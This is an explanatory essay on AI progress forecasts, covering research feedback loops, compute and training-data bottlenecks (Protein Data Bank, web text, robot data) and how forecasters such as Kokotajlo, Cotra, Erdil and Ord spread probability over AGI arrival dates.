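Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, ask under what conditions AI progress would accelerate even if the human workforce and computation did not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a strong enough feedback loop, in which better AI adds to research effort, that effort makes algorithms more efficient, and the more efficient algorithms improve AI further.

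The calculation starts from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. At those rates, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. This raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points. For the loop between capability and research effort to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain must increase research effort by more than 1%, or about 15% for each full point.

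Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has added so far by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no clear evidence that the older model made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, well short of the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even smaller.

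They therefore conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon. They acknowledge that the numbers behind this conclusion are uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. If so, and if research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is just 4% a point, which is below the threshold on either assumption.

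Acceleration could also begin and then stop. If half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI is good at improving, and half from one that it cannot improve, making the first process free would only halve the total cost. Some processes are also close to their limits. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once.

The gains may also be confined to work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in these areas first than across the whole economy. AI might then solve famous math problems while improving much more slowly at messier jobs, and so still fall short of AGI.

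### If researchers became abundant

AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computation for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. If researchers have a thousand new ideas but only enough computation to test ten, they have to choose well, and more researchers would mostly produce more ideas to test.

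How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, and measurements of this have been inconclusive. If the two are fairly good substitutes, and researchers' pay is, by one estimate, about a third of the cost of developing a model, then *a*, the exponent on the number of researchers in a standard economic model, is about a third. A thousand times as many researchers would then raise research effort tenfold.

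That would speed up progress tenfold at first, but not for long. If both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have been tripling each year, *b* is about 1, so progress would return to its old rate once algorithms had become ten times more efficient. That gain would take about ten months instead of the usual two years, and progress would then keep slowing unless research effort grew again. If researchers cannot replace experiments at all, progress would not speed up even briefly.

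In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil makes a stronger version of this argument. He points out that many important improvements in AI software seem to work only with very large amounts of computation, so researchers without the hardware might be unable to find them and would gain little from them anyway. He also doubts that a researcher's job is much easier to automate than other remote jobs, since it involves far more than writing code. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade from 2025, algorithms improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of computation no more than doubles. He calls his arguments "not very strong" because nobody has settled how complex a researcher's job is or how much it depends on computation.

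More computation would ease the shortage, and AI companies can use their revenue to buy it. But local opposition can slow construction. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Large training runs would still take months, and researchers would often need the results of one before they could design the next. A million extra researchers could plan each run more carefully and might find a way to skip some, but otherwise they would spend much of their time waiting.

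## What decades of data collection can produce

Researchers have to wait for some data, however much money they have. A well-funded company can rent more chips within weeks, but it can't find out this year how patients on a new drug will be doing in ten years. How much forty years of data collection can produce therefore depends on where the data come from.

### What sets the pace

People write reviews, recipes and arguments on the web for one another, and AI developers copy them later. How fast this text accumulates depends on how many people are online and how much each writes, and developers control neither. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and 100 tokens make about 80 English words.) The number of internet users is growing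 by only 2–4% a year.

Someone has to produce each labelled photograph or protein structure, so the rate of data collection is roughly the budget divided by the cost per item. A person can label a photograph in a few seconds, while determining a protein structure costs about $100,000. The same budget therefore buys far more labelled photographs than protein structures.

Collecting data in the physical world takes time as well as money. A robot needs an hour to produce an hour of data, although a thousand robots can produce a thousand hours in the same time. Clinical trials can't always be sped up this way. Enrolling ten times as many patients makes a trial more precise, but doctors still have to wait ten years to learn who survives for ten years. If each of these trials depends on the results of the last, only four fit in forty years. Because trials and approvals take years, Epoch AI's *AI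 in 2030*, published in September 2025, predicts that little of today's AI research will affect the drugs released in 2030.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The longest-running collection behind a famous AI result is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. A protein is a chain built from 20 types of amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. The biologist Claus Wilke told Understanding AI, in *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, that finding the order of the amino acids is "very easy" compared with finding the shape. To find the shape, scientists have usually had to grow a crystal of the protein and pass X-rays through it. Pacific Standard's *Protein Data Bank Deposits Are Life's Building Blocks* puts the average cost of finding a structure at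 between $50,000 and $250,000, and of a complicated one at $1 million to $2 million.

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, which its staff sent out on magnetic tape to anyone who asked (Feng, 2020, *Impact of the Protein Data Bank Across Scientific Disciplines*). It passed 100,000 structures in May 2014 (UC San Diego, *Protein Data Bank Archives its 100,000th Molecule Structure*) and had passed 160,000 by June 2020. The collection doubled about every three years until 2014, then grew by only about 8% a year, a rate that doubles it every nine years.

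*Impact*, a page from the Protein Data Bank's American branch, RCSB PDB, cites a 2017 estimate that replacing the archive's collection would cost $12 billion. It puts the figure above $20 billion now that the archive has more than 200,000 structures. wwPDB (2016), the international partnership that runs the archive, estimated that archiving the data costs 1–2% as much as producing it.

This money funded biological research, not AI training. Biologists worked out each structure to answer their own questions and then deposited it, so AI developers received fifty years of their work for free.

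Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well computers can predict protein shapes. Every two years, the organisers give teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018, though many of its predictions were far off. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main measure, which roughly reflects how much of the protein is in the right place. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

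DeepMind had about 132,000 protein structures to train AlphaFold 2, but also needed other data and several new methods. The program compares a protein with related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often comes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours. Detecting this pattern requires millions of sequences, which biologists had only because DNA sequencing had become so cheap.

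DeepMind also changed the network. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* credits a better internal representation of the protein and a design with built-in knowledge of geometry. Rotating a protein does not change its structure, and the designers built this fact into the network so that it did not have to be learned from examples.

### Whether half the data would have been enough

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 from scratch, matched its accuracy, and then retrained their version on random samples of the data. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how closely the predicted distances within each protein matched the true ones.

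| Model | Protein chains used for training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold, all data | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| OpenFold, 7.6% of the data | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| OpenFold, 0.76% of the data | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| First AlphaFold, at the 2018 contest | More than 100,000 | 0.62 |

The 2018 score comes from a different set of proteins, so the last two rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the new design seems to have done as well with 1,000 examples as the old one did with a hundred times as many. The archive had 10,000 structures by around 1999 and about 66,000, half of AlphaFold 2's total, by around 2010. On this evidence, much of the wait after 1999 was for better methods, more sequences and faster chips.

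There are reasons to be cautious about the 1999 date. A random sample of a modern archive is more varied than the first 10,000 structures were, because early researchers worked on proteins that crystallised easily. This variety matters a good deal. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept only a tenth of the known fold types, a model trained on about 6,400 chains did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. They also stopped training the small-sample models before those models could learn rarer structures. And they were retraining a finished design, which a team in 1999 would have had to invent with far fewer proteins to test ideas on.

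More data of the wrong kind would not have fixed AlphaFold 2's remaining errors. Some proteins switch between two very different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version that Bryant and Noé retrained without the proteins' alternative shapes. It predicted 57% of the alternatives correctly, but consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape was missing from its training data. Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 structures of RNA, a related molecule, in the whole archive.

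Collecting enough labelled photographs took far less than fifty years. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented ImageNet, with 3.2 million images that people hired online had sorted into more than 5,000 categories. Three years later a neural network called AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, entered the project's annual contest and had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Li's team could work quickly because the photographs were already on the web and almost anyone can recognise common things such as dogs. AlexNet also used a type of network that researchers had developed in the 1980s, and ran it on GPUs made for video games. The time people spend collecting data is therefore a better guide to how much each item cost to obtain than to how hard the problem was.

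### Why more data helps less and less

Researchers often describe the benefit of data with a scaling law, in which error falls as a power of the amount of data:

error = E + B ÷ D^β

Here *D* is the amount of data, *B* and β are constants, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a law of this form with an added term for model size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated β at about 0.28 for language models.

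With that value, ten times as much data cuts the removable error by 47%. Halving it takes about 12 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much.

Decades of data collection help far more if the pace of collection keeps rising. If a field collects the same amount of data every year and its removable error is 100 after the first year, the error falls to 52 after ten years and 36 after forty. About three-quarters of that improvement comes in the first ten years, and another forty years would only bring the error down to 29. If the total amount of data instead doubles every three years, as the Protein Data Bank's did until 2014, the error falls to about 7.5 in forty years.

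The law describes one method, so it cannot rule out a better method that changes *B*, β or both, as AlphaFold 2 did.

### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text from the size of Google's index. The index covers about 250 billion pages, each with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

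Villalobos and colleagues think that only 10–40% of this is good enough to use, but that developers can train on that part several times before repetition stops helping. After both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about four years, so the median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

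That estimate revised a 2022 forecast by the same group, which had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They then learned that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and other curated text, and that models benefit from repeated training on the same text. According to Epoch AI, where they work, repetition alone expanded the estimate by a factor of two to five. The newest revision, *AI in 2030*, brings the date forward again, with an estimate that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates because the leading companies mostly keep the size of their training sets secret.

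Waiting for people to write more would help very little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of web text grows by 0 to 10% a year. At 5%, it would be seven times larger in forty years, but at the recent rate, training sets grow that much in a little over two years. Using private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and Villalobos and colleagues consider it a grave violation of privacy. They also calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year. The typists' wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, and text written at that speed would probably be poor.

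### Text that models write

Developers can also have a language model write the training data. One objection is that a model cannot know more than it has already learned. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) cites findings that rare material gradually disappears when each generation of models trains on the unfiltered output of the last, a failure called model collapse. The paper concludes that synthetic text has to stay close to real sources.

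Roberts and colleagues tested training models on real documents that a model had rewritten as tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables or mathematical explanations. In one experiment they limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of real text. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on that text more than about three times made it worse. When they added rewrites by a model of the same size that had seen only that text, the new model did better than any they had trained on the original text alone.

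The rewrites contained no new facts, but the model evidently learned more from the old ones. In a second experiment, with plentiful real text, the best mixture for general web text at the largest scale was 32% rewrites. The resulting model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that had written the rewrites, with about a tenth as much training computation. It did worse on some of the others, including computer code. The largest runs used only about 10^22 operations, roughly a two-thousandth of what GPT-4 took, so the result may not hold for the leading systems.

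Reinforcement learning has had a larger effect. A developer gives a model a problem with a checkable answer, has it make many attempts, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. That is on the order of 100,000 generated tokens for each human-written one.

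This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers by verifying a proof in Lean or running the code. Epoch AI thinks models may be able to judge answers in other fields, but is unsure how broad or lasting the benefits will be. No program can check whether a new cancer drug works, so more practice of this kind would not replace a clinical trial.

By 2026, developers who run short of web text could train on other data. Epoch AI expects there to be enough data to continue scaling until 2030 if either synthetic data or images, sound and video prove useful enough.

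### The 100,000-year gap

Robots have no equivalent of the web as a source of training data. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Training a robot the same way would require video paired with the commands that moved the robot's motors. The largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year of data, which people had collected in under a year, mostly by steering robots remotely through tasks such as folding a towel. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

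Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, does not mean this as a forecast. He accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and asks when. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still called the shortage of data the main obstacle. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons, factory hands and butlers within a few years.

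His figure holds only if a robot needs as many years of experience as a language model needs of reading, and nobody knows whether it does. People learn to fold towels and carry glasses of water before they are ten, so a good learner can manage with far less experience. If methods in robotics improved as much as AlphaFold's did between the two versions, a hundredth of the data might be enough, and the gap would shrink to 1,000 years.

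The figure also assumes a constant pace of collection, but the pace has already risen. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the start-up Generalist AI, announced a collection of 270,000 hours, or 31 years, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, or 57 years. That is still less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total, though a collection that doubled every year would reach that total in about eleven years.

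Generalist AI told Robotics and Automation News (2026) that its newer model, GEN-1, succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks and needs only about an hour of robot data to adapt to a new one. If that holds for most tasks, Goldberg's comparison greatly overstates how much data each new skill requires. At 99%, a robot that handles 1,000 parcels a day still makes about ten mistakes a day. The company acknowledges that some jobs need higher reliability and that GEN-1 cannot do every task, according to The Robot Report.

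### Simulation and video

Simulation can produce years of robot data in hours, and Goldberg agrees that it works well for flying, walking and backflips. But he thinks it is unreliable for handling objects, because success depends on friction and tiny changes in shape that are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. NVIDIA uses simulation to supplement other data. To train its GR00T N1 robot model, it combined simulated data with a larger amount of web data and human video and a smaller amount of data from real robots.

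Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he argues that software cannot recover the exact movements of fingers and objects from a flat picture. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) gives some support to this view and also describes a way around the problem. The researchers added human video to a fixed amount of robot data and tested the robots on three tasks, with 20 attempts at each. They labelled the video either with estimated hand movements or with "latent actions", a code that a model learns from how the picture changes.

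| Human video added | Success with hand-movement labels | Success with latent actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 hours | 58% | 63% |
| 3,000 hours | 75% | 80% |
| 5,000 hours | 55% | 85% |

With hand-movement labels, adding the last 2,000 hours undid the entire gain. Each figure is based on only 60 attempts, so chance could explain differences of several points, but probably not that drop.

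Better video may avoid some of the difficulty. *EgoScale* (2026) used 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video that people had filmed from their own point of view. The error in predicting human actions fell by about the same amount each time the amount of video doubled, and the performance of real robots improved too. But *UniWAM* (2026) found that adding human video to robot data hindered learning when there was little of either. The combination may help only at a large scale.

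The largest test so far comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), a company with a product to sell, which announced in August that it had trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person human video. topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, reports the scores on 14 tasks after some further training on robots: 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The average gain is 11 points for each tenfold increase. If that continued, 100,000 years of video would raise the score to about 85%, which would be impressive but still well below what a robot would need to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

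Averages can hide sudden changes, however. The robots never turned a key in a lockbox after training on 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90% of the time after training on a million. Someone who had watched only the first three trials would have concluded that video did not help with this task.

More robot data also helps with tasks that the data barely covers. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1% to 44.1% as training data grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. For one type of robot, six groups of skills had less than two hours of data each. In five of those six, the model trained on the least data never succeeded, while the model trained on the most sometimes did. The amount of computation also varied between these models, so data may not explain all of the improvement.

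### How long a fleet would need

Goldberg's own proposal is to put robots to work and record what they do. The time a fleet needs to close the gap is

years = 100,000 ÷ (number of robots × share of the day they work × share of their data that is new)

| Working time and usefulness of the data | 10,000 robots | 1 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day, all of it new | 10 years | 5 weeks |
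| 8 hours a day, all of it new | 30 years | 16 weeks |
| 8 hours a day, a tenth of it new | 300 years | 3 years |
| 8 hours a day, a hundredth of it new | 3,000 years | 30 years |

The last factor matters most, because working robots repeat themselves. A welding robot in a car factory makes almost the same movements all year, and Goldberg notes that factories save little of this data. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data in four years. Although the parcels vary, the robots always do the same job. At that pace, the company would need 18,000 years to reach Goldberg's total.

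Paying people to operate the robots would give more variety. A hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours, so at $20 an hour the wages would total about $18 billion. That is close to the cost of replacing the Protein Data Bank, and a small fraction of what the largest technology companies invest in a year. The harder part would be finding enough different homes, workshops and hospitals, and deciding which of the millions of possible tasks to record.

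Ordinary customers would supply that variety for free, but few will buy a general-purpose robot before it works. Goldberg suggests starting with narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make the robots reliable enough to sell, then expanding to related jobs as data accumulate. Waymo has expanded in a similar way. If such a fleet began with 10,000 robots and doubled every two years, and a tenth of its data were new, it would close the gap in about 13 years instead of 300. By then it would have about a million robots, and most of the data would have come from the last few years.

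## How forecasters spread probability over the coming decades

Shortages of money, chips, researchers or data could slow AI progress at some point in the next forty years, and forecasters disagree about when. A single probability for the whole period doesn't show that disagreement. For example, two forecasters, Anna and Mark, could both have said at the start of 2026 that AGI had a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2065. Anna assumes a constant hazard rate of 5.6% a year. Mark thinks the current surge of investment will probably produce AGI soon, and that progress will slow if it doesn't. He gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving in the first ten years and only another 20% in the next thirty. In the table, his hazard rate is assumed to be constant within each of these periods, at about 11% a year and then 4%.

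| AGI by the end of | Anna | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 45% |
| 2035 | 44% | 70% |
| 2045 | 68% | 79% |
| 2065 | 90% | 90% |

Anna's median date is the start of 2038, and Mark's is late 2031. A government deciding whether it needs rules for AGI this decade would learn little from the 90% they agree on, because an engineer who expected the work to take at least 25 years could also say 90% while giving the first decade almost no chance.

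### Four, thirteen and forty years

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, gave a median of four years. Ajeya Cotra gave 13 and Ege Erdil gave 40.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both used the method of Cotra's 2020 report, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough training compute. Kokotajlo's estimate of the amount needed was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he thought a model could learn long projects mainly by practising short tasks. He guessed that, in addition to 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, a model might need no more than 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about twelve days.

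Cotra expected these systems to be bad at learning unfamiliar work from a few examples. She compared them to grizzly bears, which have an instinct for catching salmon. An AI could have a similar instinct for writing code and still lack a person's ability to pick up a new job. She thought developers could work around this, but only with larger models or more time. She expected a training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers by that point. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would reach that level before spending became hard to increase.

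He also answered the objection that projects take longer than planned. He argued that this applies to plans made up of steps, not to extrapolated trends, since nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to correct for optimism. He could easily picture the necessary AI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and predicted 2027.

Erdil forecast a long wait for AGI because he gave this model only even odds of being broadly right. He would roughly agree with Cotra if it was. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to AGI and would expect the kind of long wait that seems reasonable for a technology that people think is possible but have no plan for building. He thought it quite plausible that the model left out something important, even though any particular omission was unlikely to be the one that mattered.

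Erdil's forecast has a long tail that his median does not capture. He gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years, and one in five that it would exceed 175. A constant hazard rate with the same median would leave only about a 5% chance of waiting more than 175 years. His implied hazard rate is about 1.7% a year for the first forty years, 1.2% for the next 35 and 0.5% for the century after that. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take thirty years after 2030 instead of three or 300, Erdil replied that he was just giving the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition.

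Some of the progress in Erdil's median scenario has come early. He imagined AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years and an AI company earning about $30 billion a year in ten. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, less than two years after he wrote. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), about seven years ahead of his scenario.

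AI's mathematical progress and revenue had beaten his expectations by a factor of two or three, but he had considered other abilities decisive. He had expected AI to struggle with long chains of thought, complicated debugging and judging which research would be promising. Early in 2025 he wrote that progress in staying coherent over long work and in acting independently was still fairly close to the trend he expected, so he shortened his median only from forty years to thirty.

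Cotra also revised her forecast in 2025. AI systems had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at programming tasks lasting a few hours, but she still had no assistant that could reliably book flights and restaurants, and she had expected that to come first. She said that if such an assistant had also arrived, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence hardly affected his forecast.

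### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

As of April 2025, Erdil's median forecast was that remote work would be fully automated in about twenty years. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argues that people who expect this within a few years seldom explain which trend they are extrapolating. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, and nobody knows how impressive a system has to look before it can do so.

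Erdil bases his forecast on revenue, because customers pay for work that AI actually does. He starts by estimating how much revenue full automation would bring. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion if such jobs were equally common everywhere. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because a smaller share of jobs elsewhere can be done from home. He then extrapolates the revenue of NVIDIA, whose chips most AI companies buy. If it kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

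Erdil doubts it will, because very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. NVIDIA's revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, with its annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, it would take centuries to reach the target, which Erdil considers too pessimistic. He prefers a trend in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

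A small change in this assumption has a large effect. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. With no slowdown, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, the seven doublings take 26 years. If it halves each time, as in straight-line growth, they take 127 years.

NVIDIA's revenue has since grown faster than Erdil's preferred trend. In the quarter to July 2026 it was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Quarterly revenue rose by almost $50 billion over that year, compared with about $20 billion under the straight-line trend. This is evidence against a slowdown having begun by 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the 2030s, since the internet companies also grew quickly for ten years before they slowed.

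Erdil's other main argument is about the computation needed to run AI, not train it. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks. He expects the advantage to shrink further as AI takes on work that human brains do well. He thinks AI will at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers it replaces.

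At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. Erdil estimates that a human brain does 10^15, which would make the chips equivalent to about four million brains. He calculates that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year could pay for about ten times the computing power of all the brains in the world, and he treats this as a reasonable default date for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance. But if AI needs only a tenth of the computation per task that he assumes, enough computing power would become affordable six to nine years earlier, assuming chips improve by 30% to 49% a year.

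He gives full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years, roughly the same chance he gives to revenue growing without a slowdown. Part of his forecast therefore agrees with people who expect AGI soon, but he gives that part less weight than they do.

### AGI by around 2030, or slower progress

80,000 Hours also extrapolates revenue, but reaches a much earlier date. Revenue from leading AI models is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually for over four years. Another four years of such growth would bring it to $10 trillion, a level that 80,000 Hours thinks would require something close to AGI. This threshold is half of Erdil's, but if revenue triples every year, doubling the threshold adds only about eight months, so the date depends much more on whether growth slows.

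80,000 Hours expects AI progress to slow if AGI does not arrive first. It argues that a breakthrough is most likely while computation and the number of researchers are growing fastest, and that neither can keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. If both slow sharply, progress that now takes two years might take five to seven. The hazard rate, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, would then fall even if the difficulty of building AGI had not changed.

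Suppose progress continues at today's speed for five years, then slows to a third of that speed.

| Chance of AGI in a year at today's speed | Within five years | Within forty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 83% |
| 3% | 14% | 40% |

The slowdown moves much of the probability of AGI into the first few years, but it does not determine the total. A forecaster could accept that the next few years are unusually important and still think AGI is unlikely to arrive during them. Estimating the total requires other evidence about how close AI already is to AGI.

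80,000 Hours finds that evidence mostly in the length of tasks AI can complete. On METR's tests of programming, AI research and cybersecurity, the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about three hours. That length has been doubling about every four months, and at that rate models would be able to do month-long tasks in 2028. Small gains in reliability can also make a large difference. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. At 99%, the chance is 82%.

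The most serious objection that 80,000 Hours considers is that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming without learning to do work that takes months and has no clear test of success. Most office jobs involve a lot of such work. Companies would automate what they could, revenue would stop growing, and investors would have less reason to pay for larger models. 80,000 Hours replies that AI is also improving at messy tasks, though from a lower starting point. METR has found similar rates of improvement for the messier tasks in its tests, but even those tasks are far tidier than running a department.

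80,000 Hours assigns about a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects arriving within the next few years, 30% to it arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes, including a wait of decades. The total before 2036 is 70%, the same as Mark's. These figures assume no major pause in development and, according to the article, can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

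### Ord's range

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks the disagreement among experts is a reason to make a very wide forecast. For AI that could take over the world and would at least double the rate of scientific progress, his median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than 100 (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

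His hazard rate is highest in the middle of this period. A 10% chance in the first three years is about 3.5% a year. The rate then has to rise to about 6% to reach 50% by 2038, and fall below 2% after that to leave a 10% chance of waiting more than a century. If the rate is constant after 2038, his chance of such AI by 2066 is about 70%.

Ord gives several reasons for allowing so much time. AI often goes from failing a benchmark to mastering it within a year or two, but nobody knows how many more kinds of ability remain. Even if the METR trend continues exactly, nobody knows how long a task AGI would have to complete. He also thinks recent progress depends heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one by the same method.

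Ord's forecast is so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong. AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2110 and still fall within his interval. Kokotajlo's forecast is also wide, although people often cite him as expecting AGI almost immediately. Early in 2026 he gave a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with more than a one-in-ten chance that it would come after 2050. Reporting only the two medians would make Kokotajlo and Ord seem to disagree more than they do.

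### Which of the latest forecasts are comparable

Kokotajlo now works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It mainly forecasts the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier, and it titled its 10 November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That title gives no probability, and it refers to a different event from the automated coder, an intelligence explosion in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

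According to the list of AGI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus in July 2026, forecasters expected two other events: "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. A single system can meet the weaker definition by passing a few tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. The stronger definition also requires it to control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car.

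The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median arrival year of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
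| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world and at least doubles scientific progress | 2038 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

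We cannot average these dates because they refer to different events. The first event could happen while AI is still bad at law or management. 80,000 Hours reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to surpass experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that first event. The last event requires AI to beat strong professionals in every such occupation, and most of the panel to agree that it has. Agreement could take years, since people already dispute whether today's systems are AGI.

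The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it is earlier than the experts' unconditional median date. The panel's median probability that AGI will arrive before 2100 is 80%, and half of that gives AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. This figure is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the 2050 date may be too late.

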